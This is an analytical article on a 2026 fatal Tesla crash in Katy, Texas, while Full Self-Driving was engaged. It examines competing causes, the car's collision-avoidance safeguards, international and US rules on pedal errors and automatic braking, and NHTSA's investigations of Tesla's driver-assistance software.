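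An earlier crash in the same county shows how much the account of a crash can change during an investigation. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. Police initially said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and public attention turned to Autopilot. In its preliminary report that May, the NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. In October the NTSB (2021) reported that someone had been in the driver's seat, based on the damaged steering wheel and the event data recorder. In 2023 it attributed the crash to the driver's speeding and his impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

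The NTSB has previously blamed both a driver and Tesla's design for a crash. After a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in 2018, the agency cited the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, along with a design that let him stop paying attention. In a final report on the Katy crash, the NTSB could likewise cite Butler's use of the pedal and also criticize the car.

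### Could the car have accelerated by itself?

The family's alternative claim is sudden unintended acceleration, which Tesla owners have alleged for years. In 2019 Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall every Model S, Model X and Model 3 built by then. He eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes.

NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and obtained data from 118 of them. It found no case in which the motors sped up a car without someone pressing the accelerator, according to its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021). The agency concluded that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

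NHTSA also examined a theory by Ronald Belt, an outside analyst, that a faulty brake-light switch could make the brake pedal behave like an accelerator. Belt had relied on a recorder report from a Model 3 that crashed in a driveway. A bug in Tesla's reporting software had reversed the acceleration readings in that report, so the car appeared to slow down while it was speeding up. The recorder had also missed a brake press that the car's separate log captured just before the impact.

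NHTSA rejected Belt's theory, and Tesla fixed the reversed readings. Errors like these are still a good reason for investigators to compare the recorder with the logs and the video. In Katy, a missed half-second brake press would not change much, because the car had been accelerating for far longer than that.

The pedal reading is harder to doubt, and Butler's foot was almost certainly on the pedal. In the cars NHTSA studied, each accelerator pedal had two independent position sensors, and a separate processor checked them against each other, so one faulty sensor would be unlikely to produce a false reading of 100%. Butler's 2025 car is newer, but nothing made public suggests that its pedal is less reliable.

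### Deliberate acceleration

The prosecutors' explanation is the simplest one, that Butler found FSD too slow, pressed the accelerator to go faster and kept pressing. According to KPRC, investigators allege that the pressure rose steadily, as it might if a driver wanted more speed. Such a driver would also have no reason to brake until he saw the end of the street.

Drivers are commonly impatient with driver assistance. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) examined why drivers intervene while a system is assisting them. They used the accelerator most often in stop-and-go traffic, especially at traffic lights, to close the gap to the car ahead, and often described the adaptive cruise control there as "too sluggish". Butler's press of the accelerator at the stop sign looks much like these interventions.

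The main difficulty with this explanation is that a driver who only wanted to go fast would be expected to brake at the end of the street. Butler was sober and working, it was daylight, and no one has suggested why he would want to drive into the house.

A more plausible version is that Butler wanted to skip the left turn, sped up and misjudged how much street remained. Or he may have expected the software to steer or brake in time, as McGee did in Florida. Either could be reckless if he realized how fast he was going. But in either case, he would probably have tried to brake at the last moment.

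Butler may have pressed the accelerator on purpose, then seen the house and tried to brake, but pushed harder on the same pedal by mistake. In that case, a jury would have to decide whether he was driving recklessly before he made the mistake.

### The wrong pedal

Electrek argues that Butler made "a panicked wrong-pedal grab". In its account, he pulled the wheel back from an unwanted left turn and meant to brake, but his foot was already over the accelerator, and he pressed harder when the car surged forward.

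Pedal misapplication is a well-known cause of crashes. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023), written for the British government, cites an NHTSA estimate of about 16,000 such crashes a year in the United States, or roughly one in 400 of the approximately six million crashes that police record. The true number may be higher, because investigators rely heavily on drivers' accounts, and drivers often insist they pressed the correct pedal.

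Data recorded by cars point to a higher figure. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* (2022) used recordings from a national sample of American crashes between 1997 and 2015, limited to the kinds of crash that pedal errors typically cause, such as running off the end of a road. After weighting, 4.3% of these crashes showed signs of pedal misapplication, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2%. But the recorders don't capture intent, so some of the drivers may have floored the accelerator on purpose.

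As in many of these cases, the Katy data show a floored accelerator and no braking. In the recorder study, more than a third of the drivers pressed the accelerator to at least 99%. In NHTSA's 2021 review of Teslas, the pedal reached at least 85% in 97% of the crashes with data, and the driver never braked in 90%. Flooring the accelerator without braking is typical of people who believe they are already braking, though it may look deliberate.

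The length of Butler's press is less typical. It lasted about six seconds, according to Electrek, whereas in 97% of the Tesla crashes the driver began the hardest press within two seconds of the impact.

However, most of those Teslas had little room to keep going. Of the crashes that NHTSA linked to alleged sudden acceleration, 86% happened in parking lots, driveways and other tight spaces. A car accelerating from a standstill at 0.44 g, the rate estimated earlier for Butler's car, hits a wall 30 feet away in about two seconds. Butler had several hundred feet of street ahead of him, so a mistake could last longer before he crashed.

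Some drivers do keep pressing for that long. *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* (Hasegawa, Kimura and Takeda, 2020) cites research on serious crashes in which drivers held the accelerator down for one to 12 seconds.

Their own experiment measured how quickly people correct the error. Forty adults aged 18 to 32 and 40 aged 67 to 81 used pedals to try to stop a simulated car when a red signal appeared. In 90% of the trials, the center pedal worked as a brake. In the rest, it made the car speed up, and participants had to release it and press a different pedal. Both groups reacted equally fast to the signal, but the older adults took about 0.3 seconds longer to release the wrong pedal and then almost 0.6 seconds longer to press the right one.

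The age groups differed by only fractions of a second, so age-related slowing on this scale could not account for a six-second press, and Butler, at 44, was in neither group. The experiment was also easier than a real emergency because participants knew that the pedal might speed up the car. The simulated car also accelerated at the equivalent of about 1.7 g, far more abruptly than a Model 3 can. A driver who feels sure his foot is on the brake may take much longer to consider that he is wrong.

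Other facts fit a pedal error less well. In the driveway crash that Belt analyzed, the pedal went from 0% to 88% in about one second. One might expect a startled driver to stamp on the pedal like that, but the affidavit reportedly describes a steady increase. Ekambaram and colleagues found that about half of 43 British cases happened as the driver was starting off, and that most began at low speed. Butler may also have been moving slowly when the pedal press began, but was already under way.

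Butler's account is also a problem for the theory that he mistook the accelerator for the brake. Drivers who make this mistake often say that they braked and the car sped up anyway, but Butler reported a gap in his memory.

There is also no public evidence that the left turn was alarming. Electrek describes it as leading toward Butler's next delivery, so he may have been expecting it. If the software cut the corner or steered toward a parked car, the exterior cameras should have recorded it.

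### Loss of consciousness

If Butler passed out, as he told first responders, that would explain why he neither braked nor steered away from the house. Illness and distraction were the most common impairment-related factors in the British pedal-error cases, although the sample was small.

But passing out alone would not have caused this crash. If Butler's foot had been off the pedals, FSD would have kept driving and then pulled over after enough warnings went unanswered. His foot would have had to be on the accelerator when he lost consciousness, and then press it all the way down. A limp leg might rest on the pedal without flooring it, and although a seizure could stiffen the leg enough to do so, medical tests found no sign of one.

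The timing would also be a remarkable coincidence, because Butler had pressed the accelerator at the stop sign moments before. The steering is evidence against a blackout only if Butler turned the wheel to the right himself. The software may have turned it, perhaps because the car was by then going too fast to make the left turn.

On the public evidence, a blackout is the least likely of the three explanations. A pedal error explains the missing brake press more easily than the driver deliberately heading for the end of the street does. But the gradual press of the accelerator, if reporters have described it correctly, supports the prosecutors' account. The public has not seen the recordings that could settle the question.

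### What the recordings could show

The table shows what investigators might expect to find under each explanation.

| Recording | Deliberate acceleration | Wrong pedal | Loss of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator position | A controlled rise, perhaps easing off near the end | A sudden jump after the turn begins or the house comes into view | Few small adjustments |
| Force on the steering wheel | Small corrections to stay on the street | A sharp pull or a tight grip | Little or none |
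| Cabin video, if the car saved any | Driver watching the road | Driver startled and bracing | Driver slumped or rigid |
| Earlier trips | Frequent hard acceleration | Light presses to correct FSD's speed | No particular pattern |

Force on the steering wheel may be especially useful because it can help distinguish steering by the driver from steering by the car's motor. KPRC's list of the records investigators downloaded does not include cabin video, which would be the most direct evidence of whether Butler was conscious and where he was looking.

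None of these recordings would be conclusive alone, because a driver can press a pedal smoothly by mistake, and one who accelerates on purpose can still panic at the end. Synchronizing the recordings and comparing them could rule out at least one explanation.

### Complacency and the driver's responsibility

If Butler did press the wrong pedal, FSD may have made the mistake more likely. A person who had been driving all along would know where his foot was, but a driver using FSD may have grown complacent and out of practice. When the software does something unexpected, he may have only a second or two to understand the situation, take the wheel and find the right pedal.

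NHTSA has accepted part of this argument for Tesla's older system. In the defect investigation that preceded the 2023 recall, NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". At least 13 of the crashes NHTSA identified were fatal. But the finding concerned Autopilot's weak checks on drivers' attention, which Tesla has since changed, and not pedal errors.

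Laboratory research offers some support for the part about pedals. *Electric Bus Pedal Misapplication Detection Based on Phase Space Reconstruction Method* describes a different experiment, in which Hasegawa and colleagues interrupted people during a pedal task and found that longer interruptions led to worse pedal errors. A driver using FSD can go for many minutes without touching a pedal. Butler, however, had used the accelerator just before the crash, so the danger may have been that his foot was already over the wrong pedal, not that it had been idle too long.

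Costas Lakafossis made a related argument in a 2023 petition to NHTSA. Electric cars slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so their drivers seldom need the brake. Lakafossis argued that people who get used to this may press the accelerator by mistake in an emergency, and that some Autopilot features add to the risk (Federal Register, 2026). He wanted Tesla to make drivers use the brake pedal more often.

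NHTSA denied his petition in March 2026, three months before the Katy crash. Its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gives three reasons: most makers of electric cars use the same kind of braking, only a handful of crashes might be relevant, and the cars in those crashes had responded properly to their drivers. The decision covered about 2.3 million Teslas up to the 2023 model year.

That is good evidence against a defect in the pedals or in how the cars respond to them. It is weaker evidence about FSD, because a car can respond correctly to a mistake that its design made more likely. A better test would compare how often the same drivers press the wrong pedal with FSD on and off, on similar roads.

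The main reply to the complacency argument is that Butler was still responsible for the driving and that the accelerator worked as it does in any car. NHTSA's estimate of 16,000 pedal errors a year dates from 2015, when few cars had Level 2 systems, so drivers also make this mistake without driver-assistance software.

To blame FSD for the crash, one has to show that it made this kind of crash more likely. Electrek asks whether the crash would have happened if Butler had not been using FSD. Perhaps it would not have, but that does not show that FSD raised the risk, because the crash also would not have happened if he had turned down the delivery.

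But drivers can be legally responsible and still be bad at taking over suddenly. The law professor writing for Marquette University Law School asks how far manufacturers should have to design for known human weaknesses, which product liability law treats as "foreseeable misuse".

The complacency argument is much weaker if Butler accelerated on purpose, unless he did so because he trusted the car to protect him. The professor notes that evidence at the *Benavides* trial showed that pressing the accelerator left Autopilot's steering, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on, but is not certain that FSD works the same way. A driver who knew this might have expected the car to intervene before it reached the house.

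## Whether the car could have refused the driver's command

The NTSB's finding left unexplained why a car with cameras on every side had not prevented its driver from accelerating into a house. Pearl (2026) wrote in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* that the data exonerated FSD "in a way" but left questions.

Teslas have features that can cut power or brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Most work only at parking speeds or stop intervening when the driver presses hard. One might have applied in the Katy crash, but Tesla has published little about how it works.

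### Why the driver's pedal usually wins

Car makers generally program driver-assistance systems so that the driver's commands override them. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries follow, allows driving systems that the driver can override or switch off. The United States is not a party to the convention, but cars sold there generally work the same way.

This arrangement exists because a Level 2 driver is responsible for what the car does and therefore needs to be able to control it.

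Drivers also sometimes need to accelerate in an emergency. If the software slows the car for a shadow on a railroad crossing while a train is coming, the driver must be able to accelerate at once, even if the software still detects an obstacle.

False alarms are a more common problem. Tesla recalled cars in 2021 because their emergency brakes could come on unexpectedly, and NHTSA has opened several defect investigations into unnecessary automatic braking. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and the driver can quickly cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

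Some systems do override the driver, however. Antilock brakes briefly release the brakes while the driver is still pressing the pedal, and stability control can cut the motor's power in a skid. Both help the driver stop or stay on the road, which is presumably what he wants. But to stop a car whose driver is flooring the accelerator, the software has to act against what he appears to want.

### Tesla's own safeguards

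Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter from the Philippine edition of the Model 3 manual, describes four of the five features below. The fifth appears in a third-party list of Tesla alerts. The American edition of the manual may differ in some details.

| Feature | What it does | Speed at which it works | Likely effect in Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Collision Warning | Sounds a chime | About 3 to 124 mph | May have sounded |
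| Automatic Emergency Braking | Brakes before a collision | About 3 to 124 mph | Little or none |
| Obstacle-Aware Acceleration | Cuts power and sometimes brakes | Below 10 mph | None |
| Multi-Collision Braking | Brakes after an air bag or seat belt tensioner activates | Any | Probably too late |
| Pedal Misapplication Mitigation | Brakes after detecting a pedal error | Not published | Unknown, but little at most |

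Butler's speed was within the range for automatic emergency braking, but his use of the accelerator may have prevented it. According to an undated edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, the feature does not brake, or stops braking, if the driver accelerates hard while it is operating, defined as moving the accelerator pedal from below 90% to above 90%.

If the car had started braking before Butler pressed the accelerator past 90%, he would have canceled the braking by pressing further. If the accelerator was already at 100%, it could not have crossed that threshold, and Tesla's wording is unclear about whether the car would have braked.

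The house may also have been hard for the car to detect or to brake for in time. Tesla lists vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians as examples of what the car detects, but not buildings. At the end of a street like Rose Hollow Lane, every car heads toward a house until it turns. Software that braked early for the house would interfere with many normal turns, so it has to wait until a crash is nearly certain.

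Even late braking could have made a large difference. The table uses the earlier example, in which the car accelerated evenly from 15 to 73 mph in six seconds. It assumes hard braking on dry pavement, with the motor's power cut as braking begins.

| When braking starts | Speed at that point | Speed at the curb | Energy compared with 73 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before the curb | 54 mph | Car stops first | None |
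| 1 second before | 63 mph | 40 mph | 30% |
| Half a second before | 68 mph | 58 mph | 63% |

The NTSB put the car's speed at more than 70 mph when it crashed, so any automatic braking must have been very late or very weak.

Forward Collision Warning monitors up to about 525 feet ahead, farther than the car traveled in the six-second example. The chime may therefore have sounded, but no public account mentions one. It would have warned Butler of an impending collision without indicating that his foot was on the wrong pedal. If he believed he was braking, he might have responded by pressing harder.

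**Obstacle-Aware Acceleration** is meant for a driver who floors the accelerator while parked in front of something. CleanTechnica's *A Quick Look At Tesla’s Obstacle-Aware Acceleration* (2019) describes a demonstration with a tall cardboard box. The car drove into the box with the feature off, but with it on, the car beeped and lurched forward less, which gave the driver time to lift his foot. In Tesla's own example, the car still hits a closed garage door, but with less force.

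In Katy, the car had no obstacle immediately ahead when the final press began, and even from 5 mph it would have passed the 10 mph limit in less than half a second.

Tessie's *APP_w081_pmmActiveBraking* lists an alert that the car records when Pedal Misapplication Mitigation detects a pedal error and applies the brakes. The listing covers Model 3s from 2024 onward, so Butler's car probably had the feature. The listing gives no speed range or explanation of how the car identifies an error.

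Elluswamy, the Tesla executive who later gave the company's account of the Katy crash, promoted a similar ability in August 2022. He wrote that Autopilot prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers mistakenly pressed the accelerator fully instead of braking, according to Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla. His post included a video in which, he said, automatic braking had saved a person's legs.

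If that is accurate, Tesla cannot argue that its cars must always obey a floored accelerator. But Elluswamy's figure of 40 a day is about 14,600 a year, close to NHTSA's estimate of 16,000 pedal-error crashes a year for all cars in the United States. So most of the incidents he counted were probably minor bumps that police would not have recorded, or pedal presses that might not have caused a crash.

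Several things could explain why the feature did not stop Butler's car. Tesla may have limited it to low speeds, since most pedal errors happen in parking lots. The software may be designed to detect a sudden stamp on the pedal, whereas Butler reportedly increased the pressure gradually. It may also have failed to recognize the house as an obstacle in time.

The car's logs might show whether it detected the house, whether the warning sounded, and whether automatic braking started and then stopped because of the pedal. Without the logs, no one can tell whether a safeguard failed or was not designed to work in this situation.

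### International rules on pedal errors

Japan has led the effort to make cars resist pedal errors, largely because its population is aging. Older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. In September 2022, a Japanese expert proposed common international requirements to a United Nations working group, according to a meeting record on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

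UN Regulation No. 175 took effect on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record (2024). A car that meets the regulation can detect an object in front of or behind it and limit sudden acceleration toward the object.

A country can apply the regulation without requiring the equipment. Japan has decided to require it on new models of automatic passenger cars from September 2028, with an extra year for imports.

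These rules are aimed at parking accidents. *Test method to evaluate the performance of acceleration control pedal error*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a related test in which the car starts from a standstill and accelerates in a straight line. Butler's car was already moving, had begun a turn and was hundreds of feet from the house, so a car could pass such a test and still not intervene in his situation.

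The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists a proposed series of amendments from April 2025, and its *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* shows that negotiators were still working on a separate global regulation in May 2026. The global regulation matters more for American drivers because the United States takes part in the system that produces global regulations but is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation No. 175.

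### The American rule on emergency braking

No federal rule requires American cars to resist pedal errors. The closest rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 to set minimum requirements for automatic emergency braking. It requires cars to be able to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. In track tests, they must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

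The deadline for most manufacturers to meet the automatic emergency braking mandate is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency said that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

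Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it. They have now met the last of their targets, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. The voluntary standard is much weaker than the federal one. A car can meet it by slowing by 5 mph in each of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph.

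Even if the federal rule had applied to Butler's car, it probably would not have saved Avila. The rule defines emergency braking as a system that detects "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its crash-avoidance tests involve only vehicles and pedestrians, so a car could pass them without braking for a wall.

NHTSA also lets manufacturers suppress emergency braking after the driver steers sharply or presses the accelerator further. It explained this in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its response to manufacturers who wanted the rule changed. A car could therefore comply with the rule and still let a driver like Butler override its emergency braking.

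The main safety objection from the manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, was that cars would have to brake so early to avoid all contact that they would sometimes brake unnecessarily. In one simulated pedestrian crossing, the car had only 0.35 seconds to respond, and the group said that a driver behind could not react that fast.

NHTSA called the predicted increase in false alarms speculative. It estimated that the rule's benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs, and said it could use recalls to deal with cars that braked without reason. But in its November 2026 proposal, the agency asked for more data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

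False alarms would be a bigger problem for a system that could overrule a floored accelerator, because the driver would lose a quick way to cancel the system's mistakes.

### Speed limiters

A speed limiter would have been a more direct remedy in Katy. It needs only the car's speed and the speed limit, so it does not have to recognize a house or work out which pedal the driver meant to press.

If a limiter had held Butler's car to 30 mph, the car would have taken about nine seconds instead of six to cover the 390 feet in the earlier example. Butler would have had three more seconds to notice his mistake, and he could have stopped in less than 40 feet. Even if he had still hit the house, the impact would have been far weaker.

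The speed limiters now common in Europe probably would not have refused the driver's command. Since July 2024 the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars, but manufacturers can meet the requirement with a warning or an accelerator pedal that pushes back. The driver can override the system by pressing harder, as Butler did, or switch it off for the trip.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. In 2023 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that at least warn speeding drivers. Some states have passed laws that let courts order stricter limiters for people convicted of dangerous speeding, and such a device could have kept Butler's car close to 30 mph.

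Tesla's Speed Limit Mode lets the owner set a maximum speed and protect it with a PIN. The lowest setting is 50 mph, and a car at that speed has less than half the kinetic energy it has at 73 mph. But the owner has to choose the setting in advance, and it does not change with the posted limit.

A limiter tied to the posted limit also has to identify that limit correctly. A car on a highway might read a 30 mph sign on an adjacent road, and braking hard to 30 mph would then be dangerous. A safer design would stop the car from gaining speed without slowing it abruptly.

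### Limiting the accelerator while FSD is on

The case for limiting the driver's command is stronger when FSD is engaged, because the software has a planned route and speed. Flooring the accelerator on Rose Hollow Lane conflicted with both.

Tesla could restrict only long, hard presses of the accelerator that take the car far above the speed limit, and still allow the light presses that owners use at stop signs. A driver who wanted full power could switch FSD off first. Programming FSD to switch itself off after a hard press would make it clearer who was driving, but it would not slow the car.

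Such a limit would work whether the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, passed out or sped up on purpose, which is a major advantage when the reason for the press is unclear, as in Butler's case. It would also address the concern that drivers who rely on FSD become worse at taking over.

The strongest objection is that pedal errors are very rare compared with normal use of the accelerator. Suppose drivers press hard a million times with FSD on, and ten of those presses are mistakes. Software that caught all ten but misjudged one in 1,000 of the others would interfere with about 1,000 intended presses, or 100 for every mistake it caught. On a quiet street, most of those drivers would lose only a few seconds, but a sudden loss of power on a highway could cause a crash.

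A pedal that behaved differently with FSD on might also confuse drivers. Some would switch FSD off to avoid the limit, and others might trust the car to save them and pay less attention. A limit that applied only during FSD would do nothing about pedal errors when FSD was off.

Tesla also has a legal reason to hesitate. The more often its software overrules drivers, the harder it is to argue that they alone are responsible for a crash. The company's driverless Cybercab has no pedals, so its software has no pedal command to overrule, but there is also no driver who could be held responsible for a crash.

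On a 30 mph street, the arguments for a limit seem stronger. A driver escaping danger there may need a second or two of hard acceleration, but rarely six. In the earlier example, two seconds would have taken Butler's car from 15 to about 34 mph. Software that allowed two seconds of hard acceleration and then reduced the power would allow for most emergencies and still prevent a crash at 73 mph.

Tesla could test this idea without changing any cars. It could count how often drivers using FSD on residential streets hold the accelerator down for more than two seconds, then check how many had a good reason.

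## Federal defect investigations of Tesla's self-driving software

NHTSA could require Tesla to hand over fleet data of that kind. A defect investigation covers every car with a given feature, so the agency can ask how often a problem occurs as well as what caused it in a single case. In early December 2026, the agency appeared to have two defect investigations of FSD open. Both cover Butler's car, but on the public evidence his crash doesn't match the problem that either one is examining.

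### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in owners' complaints, manufacturers' crash reports and news stories. Anyone can also petition it to investigate. If a pattern looks serious, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects incidents and questions the manufacturer. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that may include vehicle tests and comparisons with other makers' cars.

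NHTSA must complete this second stage before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles*, a Reuters story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla does not recall the vehicles itself, a panel considers whether to force a recall, as E&E News reporter Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

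NHTSA must show that the vehicles have a defect and that it creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered General Motors truck wheels that had broken, often after owners overloaded the trucks. It held that a significant number of failures can establish a defect, even if foreseeable misuse by owners contributed to them.

Pressing the wrong pedal is foreseeable, but one crash is not a significant number, and NHTSA would also have to connect the error to Tesla's design.

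The table lists the main federal inquiries. An audit query checks whether a manufacturer has complied with the law and does not look for a defect.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's checks on drivers | August 2021 | 2.03 million | Recall in December 2023; review of the fix apparently still open |
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | 416,000 | Closed in July 2026 |
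| FSD in poor visibility (EA26002) | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis |
| Late crash reports (AQ25002) | August 2025 | 2.6 million | Audit query, no published result |
| Traffic violations with FSD on (PE25012) | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation |
| Certification of the Cybercab (AQ26002) | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Audit query |

### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

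The Autopilot case is the only one in the table that has led to a recall, so it is the best guide to how much evidence NHTSA gathers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes that initially included an allegation that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was insufficient, or Autopilot turned out not to be involved.

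In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 the estimate was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering. The other systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from helping to drive.

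In 111 crashes that somewhat resemble the one in Katy, the driver appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer held its lane. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

These cases show that a driver's input does not rule out a defect. NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design, which could leave a car partly under the software's control without the driver noticing. To make a similar argument about the Katy crash, NHTSA would need evidence that FSD leads drivers to press the accelerator by mistake or keeps them from noticing that they are pressing it.

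According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. The remedy was mainly a software update, so Tesla could deliver it quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.6%) by mid-2025.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and on the same day opened a review of whether the update worked, citing 20 crashes and its own early tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to one part of the update and could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency does not appear to have published a result.

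The review covers Autopilot in cars up to the 2024 model year, so it does not include Butler's car, a 2025 model with FSD.

### Crashes in poor visibility

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust.

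NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either gave no warning that the cameras' view had deteriorated or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent crashes that may be related.

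Tesla has improved the software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had the update. Tesla made a much stronger claim in an April 2025 earnings call, where, as NHTSA noted, it described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates glare problems. The engineering analysis should help establish how well the current software performs.

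The investigation covers Model 3s from 2017 to 2026, including Butler's. But the weather in Katy was clear and dry. The crash happened about 20 minutes before sunset, when glare can be severe, but Butler was driving east, with the sun behind him. Public accounts also don't mention the car failing to detect a vehicle ahead.

Glare affecting a camera would not explain a fully pressed accelerator. The crash would be relevant to this case only if the logs showed that poor visibility had kept the cameras from detecting the end of the street or the house.

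### Red lights, wrong lanes and stop signs

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reported incidents at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns: cars that ran red lights and cars that moved into oncoming lanes.

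Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. A repeatable problem points to a software defect more than to one driver's bad luck. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection.

Tesla usually responds that it has repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to intervene (Condon and Ott, 2025, *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*). NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible at all times, so it is focusing on whether FSD's maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". A driver may be watching carefully and still have no time to react if the car suddenly swerves into the opposite lane.

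By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports, though some of these may describe the same incidents. In a letter that month, the agency asked Tesla how many miles cars had driven each month with FSD on, which would help it calculate how often violations occur. It also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

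Two events in Katy might seem to belong in this investigation.

The letter defines the alleged defect to include FSD's response to signs, so a car that ignored a stop sign could count. According to the affidavit, Butler's car had slowed almost to a stop when he pressed the accelerator. If that is correct, he was responsible for the violation. An earlier version of the software did roll through some stop signs by itself, and in 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature.

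FSD was starting to turn left onto Park Brush Lane when Butler pressed the accelerator again. No one has reported that turning left there was a violation. But if the recordings showed that FSD cut across the wrong side of the road and that Butler pressed the pedal in reaction, the crash would raise the same question about supervision that NHTSA is investigating. The agency has said it may also consider other types of violation.

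The car also went straight where it had to turn right, but by then Butler was controlling the speed and the car was going too fast to turn. Blaming FSD for that violation would require evidence that it made an error before he took over.

NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded this investigation as of early December 2026, 14 months after opening it. The lack of an upgrade is weak evidence about what investigators have found, because NHTSA took 17 months to upgrade the visibility case.

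### How the Katy crash counts under the reporting order

Many of the incidents in these cases came from crash reports that NHTSA requires manufacturers to file. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A manufacturer must report a crash that meets the conditions below within five calendar days of learning of it.

| Condition for a Level 2 car | Katy |
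|---|---|
| The crash happened on a publicly accessible road | Very probably met, because the car left a public street and hit the curb before the house |
| The system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | Met, because FSD was signaling a turn shortly before |
| Someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user" | Met, because Avila died |

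Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that its software handed over control, or the driver took it, just before impact.

The order requires a report of a death whether or not the person was in the car. Avila meets its definition of a vulnerable road user, which covers anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. Since June 2025, a crash involving a Level 2 car has not required a report solely because a vehicle was towed, though a crash involving a driverless car still does.

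Tesla could not delay its report by arguing that the driver was to blame. Under the order, a company has notice of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, including a news story, even if the information is unverified. Elluswamy's post shows that Tesla knew about the Katy crash by 22 June, so its report was due by Saturday, 27 June at the latest. The order extends some weekend deadlines, but not this one. If the car alerted Tesla's servers on the night of the crash, the report was due by 24 June.

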